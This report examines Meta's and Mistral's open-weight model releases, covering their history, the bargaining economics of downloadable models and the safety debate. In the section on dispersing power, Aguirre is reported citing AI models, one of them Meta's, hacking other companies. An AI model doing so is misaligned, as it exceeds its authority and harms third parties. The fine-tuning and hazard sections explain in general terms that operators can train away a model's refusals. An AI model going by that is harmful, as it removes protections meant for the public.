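# Open-weight AI models from Meta and Mistral: their effect on the power of closed labs, and their safety costs

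## What Meta and Mistral release, and what it means to publish a model's weights

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram, and Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, train large AI models and publish the weights of some of them online for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers learned in training, and together with the code to run them they make up a working model. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly keep their weights private, including those of their strongest models, and sell access through an app or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). These are closed models, and a developer that keeps its strongest models closed is a closed lab.

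Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it, whatever its maker later decides. This gives a company or ministry an alternative if a closed lab raises prices or cuts off service, but it also lets a fraudster keep using the model. How much bargaining power customers gain, and how much harm downloads allow, are mostly empirical questions, and the evidence on them is uneven.

### What weights are

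A language model is a very long calculation. It turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds those with billions of stored numbers in a fixed order, and produces a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The stored numbers are called weights, or parameters. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets their values. It starts with random values, runs the model on a stretch of text, measures how poorly the model predicted the next token, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of tokens, the developer stops training and saves the weights.

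Publishing a model's weights means publishing more or less everything the model can do, because abilities such as translating Portuguese or finding a bug are not stored in labelled parts of the file that a developer could remove before release.

Even a small model's weights make a large file. Muse Glimmer, a small model that Meta released in August 2026, has 30 billion weights, which take up 60 billion bytes at the usual two bytes each. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) gives 55 gigabytes of memory, which is about the same amount if a gigabyte is counted as 2^30 bytes rather than a billion. Meta's engineers got the model below 20 gigabytes, small enough for a home computer with one consumer graphics card. The standard way to shrink a model like this is to round each weight to fewer digits.

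Muse Spark Open, which Meta released on 15 October 2026, has 816 billion weights. Two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). That leaves roughly ten bits per weight, so the desktop version must also use rounded weights. It is fast enough to be practical because the model uses only 42 billion of its weights for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. At one byte per weight, Apple's chip, which reads 1.2 terabytes a second, takes about 35 milliseconds to read 42 billion weights. Reading all 816 billion would take about two thirds of a second per token.

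### Who runs the model

With a closed model, every request goes to computers that the developer controls or rents. The developer can screen requests and replies, log them, suspend accounts, and change or retire the model. Meta itself released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), people could use it on Meta's website, in its app or, if Meta had selected them, through a private API preview.

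With an open-weight model, these powers pass to the operator, the person or organisation that runs the model and decides how it is used. The developer no longer sees the requests, and if it publishes a better version, it cannot make anyone switch.

A customer without the hardware can rent the model from a host, a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines and sells access to it. Meta listed seven platforms offering Muse Spark Open on the first day, including Groq, Together AI and Nebius. Using a host is much like using a closed model, because requests go to the host's computers and the host can log or refuse them. But if one host raises its price, the customer can buy access to the same model from another, and if every host dropped it, the customer could still download the weights and find a machine to run them on.

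Publication is also very hard to undo. Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, has posted a converted version of Meta's model, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, on Hugging Face, the main public library for AI models. Meta could delete its own page and might persuade Hugging Face to delete Unsloth's, but it could not delete the copies on private disks.

When Mistral presented its Large 4 model in October 2026, it made a selling point of open weights. It argued that a closed provider's refusals can block legitimate security research, and that losing access to a model during a cyberattack is itself a security risk. Mistral has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is right on the narrow point that a supplier cannot take away weights an operator keeps on its own machines.

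### Fine-tuning and the two levels of safeguard

Whoever holds the weights can also change them through fine-tuning, which is further training that alters how a finished model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the operator collects examples of the answers they want and trains the model on those alone, using the same error-correcting procedure as the original training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Either can cost a tiny fraction of what the original training did. Meta encourages both, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by the Meta team behind the PyTorch programming library, announced support for them on the day the weights came out. A hospital could use fine-tuning to teach a model its record-keeping conventions, but someone else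 could use it to train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

That habit is a model-level safeguard, meaning that the developer trained it into the weights. System-level safeguards, such as request filters, usage monitoring and account bans, operate outside the model. Closed labs use both, and so did Meta while Muse Spark was closed. Meta attributed the model's refusals on biological and chemical weapons to filtering of the training data, safety training and system-level guardrails. A download of the weights includes the effects of the filtering and safety training, but not the guardrails, which run on Meta's servers.

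According to PyTorch, Meta gave the model further safety training before releasing the weights, so that it would better resist misuse when nothing else filters or monitors its use. The documentation included with the download, quoted in Lambert's newsletter essay *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), still recommends that operators add their own guardrails, but the model works just as well without them.

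Mistral also relies on safeguards inside the model. It reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests on average. This figure describes the weights as released, before any later fine-tuning, so it is a poor guide to the model's tamper resistance, which is how well its safeguards survive changes to the weights.

### Why "open-weight" is not "open source"

Companies use "open weights" and "open source" almost interchangeably. The PyTorch post has "open weights" in its title but calls the same model "a top open source choice for safety" in its second paragraph. The "open source" label is wrong by the standards of the software world.

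Open-source software comes with its source code, the readable text that a programmer would edit, and with a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the usual definition, extended it to AI in October 2024. Under its version an open-source AI system needs published weights, the code used to train and run it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Weights alone are closer to a compiled program, the form in which most commercial software ships. One can run them and patch them, but they do not show how the developer made them. (The comparison is imperfect. Fine-tuning a model is far easier than editing a compiled program.)

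A release can fall short of being open source because of its licence or because of what it leaves out. Muse Spark Open comes under Meta's own licence, which has commercial restrictions and an acceptable use policy. Lambert considers the policy alone enough to make it "extremely not open-source" by the software community's standards. Muse Glimmer uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such restrictions. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed this as an improvement on the "janky" licences of Meta's older models (Willison 2026, *Introducing Muse Glimmer*). But even Apache 2.0 covers only what the developer chooses to publish, and it does not require anyone to release training data. The term "open-weight" means only that anyone can download the weights, whatever the licence terms and whatever else is published.

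### Meta's releases, from LLaMA to Muse

Meta came to open weights partly by accident. Its academic-style laboratory, Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), dates from 2013. In February 2023 FAIR announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and the licence ruled out commercial use. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, which made LLaMA an open-weight model in practice.

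Meta deliberately published the next model, Llama 2, in July 2023 and allowed most businesses to use it. Llama 3 followed in April 2024. Llama 3.1, released that July, included a much larger version with 405 billion weights. Llama 4 came out in April 2025.

FAIR made only the first LLaMA, though people often credit it with the whole series. In the month FAIR announced that model, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set up a separate product group for generative AI, known inside the company as GenAI. The Llama 2 paper carries GenAI's name, and the same group led the work on Llama 3 and Llama 4. Some FAIR researchers contributed to these later models. An academic laboratory publishes as a matter of course, but from Llama 2 onwards the flagship weights came from a group with products to ship, so it makes more sense to treat their publication as a business decision, which the company could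 reverse.

For a while, Meta reversed its policy of releasing model weights. Llama 4 had drawn "yawns from developers and accusations of benchmark gaming" (Abdullahi, *Meta Debuts 'Muse Spark' AI, Challenging Rival Models From OpenAI, Google*, 2026). In June 2025, after Meta had spent $14.3 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI, Zuckerberg announced a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang (The Next Web, *Meta's Muse Spark is here*, 2026). FAIR became part of the organisation, and a new team inside it took on the next generation of flagship models. Meta released the first of these, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, but kept the weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier strategy.

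Four months later Meta began publishing weights again, starting at the low end of its range. Muse Glimmer, released on 10 August 2026, is a distilled model, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, here from the Muse Spark line. Raschka notes in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that it was Meta's first open-weight language model since the Llama series. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists Meta Superintelligence Labs as the author, so this model is not FAIR's either.

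Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. It is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with the extra safety training described above; Meta had offered 1.2 as a closed model since August. Meta already had Muse Spark 1.3 by then, and because the open model looked weaker than 1.3, some observers suspected that the safety training had damaged it. Lambert thinks they should have compared it with 1.2. Against that version, it drops one point on a widely used composite of benchmarks, which is a small loss if the training does what Meta hopes.

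Neither version was Meta's best model by that week. On 12 October the company had launched Muse Wonder and a larger variant, Muse Wonder Full, which *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) describes as Meta's most capable models. Customers can use them through Meta's API and its coding product but cannot download them. Three days later, Wang stated the policy explicitly: "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*).

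Meta is now a closed lab that also publishes weights. Google is in a similar position, with closed Gemini models and smaller, open Gemma models. Llama 3.1 was Meta's best model when it was published, but the view of Meta as a company that gives away its best work is now a couple of years out of date.

### Mistral, and the Chinese labs ahead of it

Mistral is partly an offshoot of the LLaMA project. Two of its three founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, were among LLaMA's authors at FAIR, and the third, Arthur Mensch, came from Google DeepMind. Their first model, Mistral 7B, was released in September 2023 with 7 billion weights and an Apache 2.0 licence. Mixtral followed in December and did much to popularise the mixture-of-experts design among open-weight developers. But when Mistral launched the first Mistral Large in February 2024, it sold access without publishing the weights,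 much as a closed lab would.

Mistral's recent flagships have been open. On 2 December 2025, Mistral (2025) released Large 3 under Apache 2.0. The model has 675 billion weights, 41 billion of them active for any one token. The release included both the base model and the fine-tuned one. A base model has not yet been trained to follow instructions and normally has not had most of its safety training either, so an operator who starts from it has fewer refusals to remove. Medium 3.5 followed in April 2026.

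Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. In the meantime, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities tested a less moderated version for weaknesses. On 29 October Mistral released the weights of the full model, which has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. This version had three more weeks of reinforcement learning than the preview, with large gains in coding and cybersecurity, so it was more capable than the one the first testers had seen. Mistral can't reverse such a change in copies people have already downloaded, as a closed lab could with a model that runs only on its own servers.

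Mistral publishes its flagship, while Meta publishes a model one tier below its own. Chinese labs lead the open-weight field overall, chiefly Moonshot AI with its Kimi models, Zhipu AI with GLM, and DeepSeek. Two days after Muse Spark Open came out, Lambert placed it close to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which were already two and three months old. By Lambert's count, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have ranked above the best Western one without that release and the first model from the American company Reflection. Mistral's Large 4 has since narrowed the gap. Mistral calls it the best open-weight model for coding, though it is level with GLM-5.3 on one of the main coding indexes. For overall ability, the company claims only a place "among the world's most capable open models".

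This limits how much of the benefit or harm of open-weight models can be attributed to Meta and Mistral. If both stopped publishing, customers looking for an alternative to a closed lab would still have most of the strongest open-weight models to choose from, and criminals would still have access to the same models. The loss would fall mainly on buyers who cannot or will not use a Chinese model. There may be many of them. Lambert finds that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and performance, even when the Chinese ones come out first.

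## Economic theory: how a downloadable alternative changes a customer's bargaining position

An open-weight model can lower the price a customer pays for a closed one even if the customer never runs it. It gives the customer what economists call an outside option, which is something to fall back on if talks with a supplier fail. A buyer who has none must accept the supplier's terms or do without.

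Published weights give customers a cheap outside option because many hosts can sell the same model. These hosts didn't pay to train it and can't stop each other from offering it, so one that charges far more than its running costs risks losing customers to one that charges less. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, makes this point about R1, which DeepSeek published in January 2025. The cost of renting chips limited what anyone could charge for running R1, regardless of what price DeepSeek might have preferred.

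Real hosts are less uniform than this suggests. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, sent the same test questions to competing hosts of six open-weight models, three of them Meta's and one Mistral's. The most expensive host of Llama 3.1 8B charged 8.8 times as much as the cheapest, though for Mistral Small 3.2 the ratio was only 1.5. More expensive hosts were faster but no more accurate. On multi-step maths, Llama 3.3 70B scored from 40% to 75% depending on the host, since hosts compress the weights to different degrees and use different software. The cheapest host scoring within five points of the best one charged, at the median, half as much as the most expensive. Customers can get this lower price only if they test hosts and later retest them, because the best choice sometimes changed over six weeks.

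Hosts also need spare machines to serve customers who switch. Taboga recounts that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of capacity. One customer can credibly threaten to leave for an open-weight model, but hosts may be unable to serve a thousand who leave in the same week.

A customer that has built its systems around a closed model has less bargaining power when its contract comes up for renewal than when it first signed, because leaving would now mean rebuilding. A downloaded model is still available as an outside option at renewal, since nobody can withdraw the copy. A second closed lab is a less reliable fallback, as it could raise its price or drop its product before then.

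### A worked example

Suppose a closed model is worth $100,000 to a customer over the life of a contract and costs the lab $10,000 to serve. A deal creates a gain of $90,000. If the two sides split it evenly, each gets $45,000 and the price is $55,000.

If the customer can also use an open-weight model worth 60 to it after running costs, a deal for the closed model adds only 30 to what the two sides would have without one. The customer gets half of that 30, which brings its total to 75. It still buys the closed model, but pays 25, which is 30 less than it would pay without the open-weight alternative.

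These figures come from the Nash bargaining solution. Let V be the closed model's value, c the cost of serving it, and d the customer's disagreement point, meaning what the customer has if there is no agreement. The lab's disagreement point is zero. The solution is the price p that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, (V − p − d)(p − c), which gives p = (V + c − d)/2. Each unit of value in the alternative therefore lowers the price by half a unit. A switching cost of 20 cuts d from 60 to 40 and raises the price to 35.

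Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, thought it naive to treat an outside option as the disagreement point. In their analysis, a threat to leave affects the price only if the customer would gain by leaving. Without any alternative, the customer pays 55 and gets 45. If an alternative is worth 60, the lab has to match it by cutting the price to 40, but no further, because at 40 the customer has no reason to leave. An alternative worth 40 after switching costs is worse than the deal the customer would get anyway, so the threat to take it is empty and the price stays at 55. This outside option principle predicted the outcomes of their experiment well compared with the conventional rule. Some later laboratory experiments repeat the finding, while in others people's demands rise gradually with the value of their alternative.

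Either rule can apply to open weights, depending on what the customer does during the talks. A company that already runs an open-weight model alongside the closed one keeps getting its 60 during a dispute, so 60 is its disagreement point and the price should be close to 25. A company that would have to break off talks and migrate has only an exit, so it pays 40 or 55.

The closed lab can also win back ground by improving its product. Suppose it releases a model worth 160 while the open one stays at 60. With no alternative the price would be 85. If the open model counts as the disagreement point, the price is 55, which is still 30 less, but a discount of 35% where it used to be 55%. Under the outside option principle the discount disappears. The customer would get 75 from an even split, more than the open model offers, so it pays the full 85. (The discount runs out once the closed model is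 worth 130.)

| Closed model's value | Customer's alternative | Price if the alternative is the disagreement point | Price under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 55 | 55 |
| 100 | open model worth 60 | 25 | 40 |
| 100 | the same, less a switching cost of 20 | 35 | 55 |
| 160 | none | 85 | 85 |
| 160 | open model worth 60 | 55 | 85 |
| 160 | the same, less a switching cost of 20 | 65 | 85 |

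A downloaded copy can give a customer less leverage as closed models improve, even if the copy gets no worse. How quickly this happens depends on the job and on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. If the copy already sorts a customer's invoices without mistakes, a better closed model is worth no more to that customer than the last one, and the customer keeps the leverage for years.

### Switching costs and lock-in

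The switching cost of 20 has many sources. Taboga includes the chat history left with the old provider, coding agents already configured and given permissions, credentials for connected tools, and prompt libraries and internal tests tailored to one model. The value of 60 also needs scrutiny, because closed labs sell the model together with tools, search, machines and contractual guarantees, none of which come with a download. A bank that downloads a model, for example, has no supplier to hold liable if something goes wrong. A hosting company can provide some of what is missing for a fee.

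Customers seem slow to switch models for a lower price alone. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many models, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. The study compared different models and did not track what happened when a model's price fell, so it is weak evidence about how any given customer would respond to a price cut.

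A customer can also pay the switching cost in advance. The company that would need to spend 20 to move therefore pays 55 under the outside option principle. If it spends the 20 now and keeps the open-weight model running well enough to take over during a dispute, the price drops to 25, a saving of 30. If the company could only switch to the model permanently, and not rely on it during a dispute, the price drops to 40, a saving of 15, which is less than the 20 it spent. So the standby pays for itself only if it is ready to take over during a dispute, which takes more than having the weights on a disk.

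Lock-in also grows with use, which affects how open a developer wants to be. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) analyses this over two periods. At the start, one developer supplies a deployer, a company that adapts the AI model into a product. The developer picks a high or low fee and a level of openness, η, which can mean anything from good documentation to downloadable weights. The deployer then does an amount Q of adaptation work, which costs cQ²/(1 + η), where c is now a scaling factor for adaptation costs. Openness makes the work cheaper, so the deployer does more of it.

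In the next period, a rival offers an equally capable model. The deployer's experience divides the cost of adapting the old model by 1 + kQ, where k measures how much the deployer learns from use. But the material the old developer made public also helps the deployer adapt the rival's model, and divides that cost by 1 + η. If both developers then charge the same fee and are equally open, the deployer stays with the old model as long as kQ is at least η.

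If learning is weak, the developer gains too little from keeping the deployer, so it opens up fully, charges a high fee while it can, and loses the customer. If learning is somewhat stronger, the developer keeps the deployer by being less open. If learning is stronger still, the developer cuts its fee to encourage use. The extra experience makes it harder for the deployer to leave, so the developer can be more open again. With one set of illustrative values from the paper, the formulas give an openness of 1.5 (the maximum) when the strength of learning, k, is 0.1, 0.33 when k is 0.2, and 1.29 when k is 0.25. A very open release may therefore come from a developer that expects to lose its customers or from one that is confident of keeping them.

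This creates a problem for any law requiring full openness. A developer that was charging a low fee to build loyalty could no longer keep the customer, so it would charge more early on. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap if the early loss outweighs the later gain from easier switching. The trap can disappear if what the customer has learned carries over to other models.

The paper's analysis doesn't fully fit Meta and Mistral because it leaves out rival hosts. It assumes that the developer controls the price of its service however open its model is. That fits the paper's main case, in which customers buy Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models through Alibaba's own cloud. But Mistral could not keep a high fee on Large 3 for long, because the licence lets any host serve it. The analysis of lock-in does carry over. A customer that spends two years tuning its prompts and tests to one closed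 model raises its own switching cost, and can expect to pay more at renewal as a result.

### Why a company gives weights away

In the worked example, the open-weight model saves the customer up to 30, but its developer earns nothing from this saving, so it must benefit in some other way.

In a public letter in July 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's rules for phone apps. Meta also had little revenue to lose by publishing its models, since "selling access to AI models isn't our business model" (quoted in Jamison and Yu, *Competing for the Future of AI*, 2026). In terms of the example, Meta was a customer building its own outside option. It needed a good model for its own products, and once it had paid for the training, publishing the model cost comparatively little.

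Cheap models can also raise demand for the other products a company sells. Taboga compares this with the history of open-source software, where Microsoft went from open hostility to selling Linux on its cloud, and Amazon built a business on database and server programs that other people had written. A company that controls a bottleneck, such as machines or the relationship with the customer, gains when the products used alongside it become cheap. Some of the companies campaigning for open weights are in this position. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter, with Nvidia among the signatories, arguing that open weights encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. Microsoft rents out the machines that run open-weight models and Nvidia makes the chips, so both have a commercial interest in the argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

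Companies that sell only models are more exposed to competition. Over the three days around Kimi K3's release, shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese labs that depend on their models, fell by 35% and 17%. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which have other large businesses, fell by about 1%. Taboga warns that the same days brought company results, a wider repricing of chip shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran, so the falls are weak evidence at most. Mistral has no advertising business, so in this respect it looks more like Zhipu than Meta. It has to earn its money from hosting, its API and work for large organisations. Open weights can help it win that work, because a ministry that worries about relying on a young company knows it could keep the model running if Mistral failed.

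Another reason to release weights is the hope of drawing developers in. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) describes how people who build on a company's free tools end up with systems that fit that company's other products. Alexandr Wang made a similar argument in October 2026, saying that users will start small and scale up. Presumably Meta wants them to scale up to the models it charges for. A customer that adopts Meta's weights to get away from OpenAI may therefore be negotiating with Meta two years later.

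Jamison and Yu tried to estimate these motives from data. For 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, covering July 2023 to October 2025, they scored how open each one was and counted the new models that developers built on it each month. By their estimate, the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs. They explain the rest by what the owner learns from developers who build on its model. These developers produce training data, bug reports and tuning recipes that help the owner make a better successor. For both Meta and Mistral, the estimated short-run payoff is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

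However, the long-run motive is partly built into the method. Jamison and Yu assume that each company chose the degree of openness that maximised its profit, so they attribute any value that present income can't explain to future gains. A wish to attract researchers, or a misjudgement, would look the same in the data. To work out the costs of openness, they also set the short-run payoff per adopter at 2.5, but their next step estimates it at 0.03. Feeding the new figure back into the first step did not produce a stable answer. It is quite plausible that Meta and Mistral publish mainly for later gains, but the "less than half" figure is not reliable.

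### When the publisher stops, or leaves it to others

A company that publishes its models for commercial reasons will stop when those reasons go away, most obviously when it succeeds. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, found that companies are less likely to release a model openly the further it is ahead of its rivals, although large technology companies are more likely to do so than others. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result by theory. In its analysis, a developer and a specialist company bargain over the revenue from an adapted model, and the more open the developer is, the more direct revenue it gives up in exchange for a gain in reputation. Partial openness can be worthwhile when the developer's model is weak, because the specialist's improvements bring in the money, but once the model is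 good, the developer does better by closing it and charging for access. The analysis includes no rival developer, so it leaves out the motive of undercutting a competitor, which may matter a good deal for Meta.

Jamison and Yu's data also support this. They estimate that openness attracts developers to weaker models, but that the effect shrinks as quality rises and turns negative at a quality score of about 0.43. The best model in their sample scores 0.575. They suggest that large models are too expensive for most people to run at home, which makes having the weights less valuable.

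Meta has behaved much as the commercial theory predicts. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (Nolan, 2025) reported the company's change of tone on open-sourcing in July 2025, nine months before Muse Spark. Zuckerberg's stated reason was the risk from superintelligence. Because the commercial theory predicts the same decision, the decision alone can't show which reason counted for more.

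When a publisher stops releasing open models, customers who have already downloaded one lose nothing at first. Over the next model generation or two, they move from the upper half of the table to the lower half, as closed models improve and theirs does not. A publisher that also sells a closed model has a lasting incentive to keep its free model clearly worse than its paid one, which limits the leverage customers get from the free model even if releases continue.

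Free-riding is a separate difficulty. Every customer of every closed lab, including companies that compete with the publisher, can use a published model as a bargaining chip without contributing to its training. Other developers can free-ride too. If the best open-weight model is already worth 60 to the customer in the example, a company that publishes one worth 64 pays the full cost of training but lowers the closed lab's price by only a further 2 under the Nash rule, or 4 under the outside option principle. A company that only wants to make its rivals' product cheap should let somebody else publish. With Chinese labs releasing strong models every few months, Meta could often have left it to them. A company that wants developers to build on its own model has the opposite incentive, because a competitor's release threatens to take those developers away. Attracting developers is probably the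 stronger motive for Meta and Mistral today.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of what buyers who cannot use Chinese models would lose if Meta and Mistral stopped publishing weights. For a ministry in that position, the value of the alternative might fall from 60 to 30. The ministry would then pay 40 instead of 25 under the Nash rule, and 55 instead of 40 under the outside option principle.

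*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) proposes public funding, so that open models do not depend on the incentives of a single commercial sponsor. This would address free-riding the way governments usually do, by making everyone pay. However, the main risk to open models would then be a change of government instead of a change in a company's strategy.

### Who gets the discount

Large customers gain the most bargaining power, because switching costs do not grow in proportion to size. For a company ten times as big as the one in the example, the closed model is worth 1,000 and costs the lab 100 to serve, and the open one is worth 600. Its switching cost might be only twice as high, at 40, because it rewrites its prompts and tests once, however many requests it sends. Its alternative is then worth 560, more than the 450 it would get from an even split. Under the outside option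 principle, it pays 440, or 44 per unit of business, compared with 55 for the small company.

The lab posts one price for individual subscribers, who can take it or leave it. In principle, people with no bargaining power gain the most from an alternative. If the closed model is worth 100 to them, a lab that could set a price for each person would charge 100 to someone with no alternative and only 40 to someone who could use an open model worth 60. But the lab can't easily tell these people apart. It can charge everyone 100, keep only the customers without an alternative, and earn 90 from each after costs, or it can charge 40, keep everyone, and earn 30 from each. It will cut the price only if more than two thirds of its customers could use the open model. Taboga thinks the buyers able to turn published weights into a working service are an "important but small subset". Hosts and ready-made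 apps enlarge that group, though perhaps not to two thirds.

Closed labs sell models ranging from small and cheap to large and expensive, so a lab can cut the price of a small model that competes directly with free weights and leave the price of its flagship alone. Individuals would benefit from that cut, and they can always switch to an open-weight model through a host without negotiating. But an individual who wants the strongest closed model would still pay the posted price.

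## The arguments for open release as a governance tool, and for open release as a hazard

People who defend open weights as a tool of governance usually want to limit what a handful of companies can do to everyone else, as well as to lower prices. Their critics mostly agree about what happens when a developer publishes weights, but think those effects make some models too dangerous to publish.

Both sides set out their views in the summer of 2026. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, some US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft and Nvidia signed an industry letter supporting open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which came out on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Meta and Mistral. By 2 August it had 235, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Google and OpenAI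 signed within days, although both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic had not signed when Axios published *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The leading American labs therefore all say they oppose a ban, and the dispute is over which models a developer can safely publish and who should decide.

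### Dispersing power

In August 2026 Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, named "balance of power as the foundation of safety". Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. Whoever controls the most capable AI will have great power over everyone else.
2. If developers keep their weights private, a few companies or governments will hold that control.
3. Concentrated power is dangerous even when the people who hold it mean well.
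4. Publishing weights passes a real share of the control to others, without creating a worse danger.

Therefore developers should publish.

Yann LeCun, the founding director of FAIR, has argued for years that people will get most of their information through AI assistants, and that a few companies should not control all of them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that the developer of a closed model decides alone what the model will and won't do, whereas anyone who downloads a model can set different rules for it. (One of the paper's 25 authors, Joelle Pineau, worked at Meta.) Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has tried to destroy Meta's surveillance business, wrote that it almost never agrees with Zuckerberg but had to on this issue.

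Downloading a model gives people only limited control over AI. Kapoor and colleagues expect open weights to do little about concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing power. Somebody also has to pay to train the next model, and Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for the Llama 2 family alone cost about $6 million. Downloads are also most useful to people who own powerful machines, and a bank can run Muse Spark Open far more easily than most individuals can. That limits how far open release can answer Zuckerberg's complaint, quoted in eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*, that other labs tilt power away from individuals by building AI for companies and governments.

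Meta doesn't follow the argument very far itself. Most of the concrete plans in Zuckerberg's essay are for things like personal agents, tutors and free accounts. An account lets someone use a model, but the company running the service still controls it. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, notes that Zuckerberg had recently suggested it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Meta is keeping Muse Wonder secret too, and Wang cited security and performance as the reasons.

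Jeremy Daly, a technology blogger, objects that Zuckerberg presents a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta. Governments could also require independent audits, make companies liable for harm or regulate high-risk uses. This is a good objection to the claim that release is the only check on the labs, but it doesn't show that release is a bad check. Release is already available, so it may be useful to a government that is slow to pass laws.

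Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, disputes the claim that dispersal creates no worse danger. A balance of power between people only helps if people control the systems. Fortune (2026) reports that Aguirre pointed to at least three cases of AI models, one of them Meta's, hacking other companies, and asked why Meta thinks anyone could control something far smarter. If nobody can, releasing the weights gives more people a system they can't control. Keeping the weights private would not solve that problem either, and Aguirre proposes pausing advanced AI development altogether.

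### Inspection and defence

Another argument for release is that outsiders who have the weights can find some of the flaws that developers miss or may not want to advertise. On this view, somebody fixes a flaw once people know about it, so published models should end up safer than closed ones. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that researchers and regulators can scrutinise open tools more easily, the NZ Herald reported, and the signatories of the 2026 letter say much the same.

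The premise about outsiders is well supported. Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed labs regularly retire models, after which nobody can repeat experiments that used them. Some research, such as simulating how people behave online, including abuse, is impossible on a model that filters its output. But weights alone are not enough to trace how a bias gets from the training data into a model. Researchers also need the data, which few developers publish.

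The claim that somebody fixes the flaws is the weak step in the argument. A closed lab can correct its model for every user at once. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but can't guarantee that anyone will adopt it. Products built on the old weights inherit the flaw, and attackers can study open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models. The letter's signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which has often become more secure because more people could inspect it. But a programmer can often repair software by editing a few lines, whereas repairing a model generally means more training, with less certainty that the repair worked.

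A developer can also give researchers access to the weights without giving them to everyone. But the developer then chooses who examines its product, and one with something to hide may choose researchers who are unlikely to find it.

The letter's signatories say that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength. Defenders also need models that a supplier can't restrict or withdraw, as Mistral argued when it presented Large 4.

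A new release mainly helps defenders if attackers already have an equally good model. Otherwise it helps both sides, and the question is which gains more. Kapoor and colleagues note that an attacker needs to find only one weakness while a defender has to deal with all of them, but that defenders have better access to their own systems. Mistral's early programme for security companies and state authorities suggests a way to help defenders alone. But Mistral could have ended that programme at any time, which is what the signatories worry about.

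### Why publication can be a hazard

The main argument against release combines several facts about downloads:

1. Some people want to cause serious harm, and a capable enough model would help them do it.
2. They can train away the refusals in a model they have downloaded.
3. Nobody can watch what they do with their copy, or ban them from using it.
4. Nobody can recall the copies once the harm comes to light.

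So a developer that publishes a capable enough model creates a danger that it can neither see nor stop.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made an early version of this case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They were concerned about disinformation, email scams and attacks on critical infrastructure, and looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness. Bengio and colleagues describe the same properties of downloads but recommend no particular policy. They add that the benefits of publishing models too weak to be dangerous may outweigh the risks.

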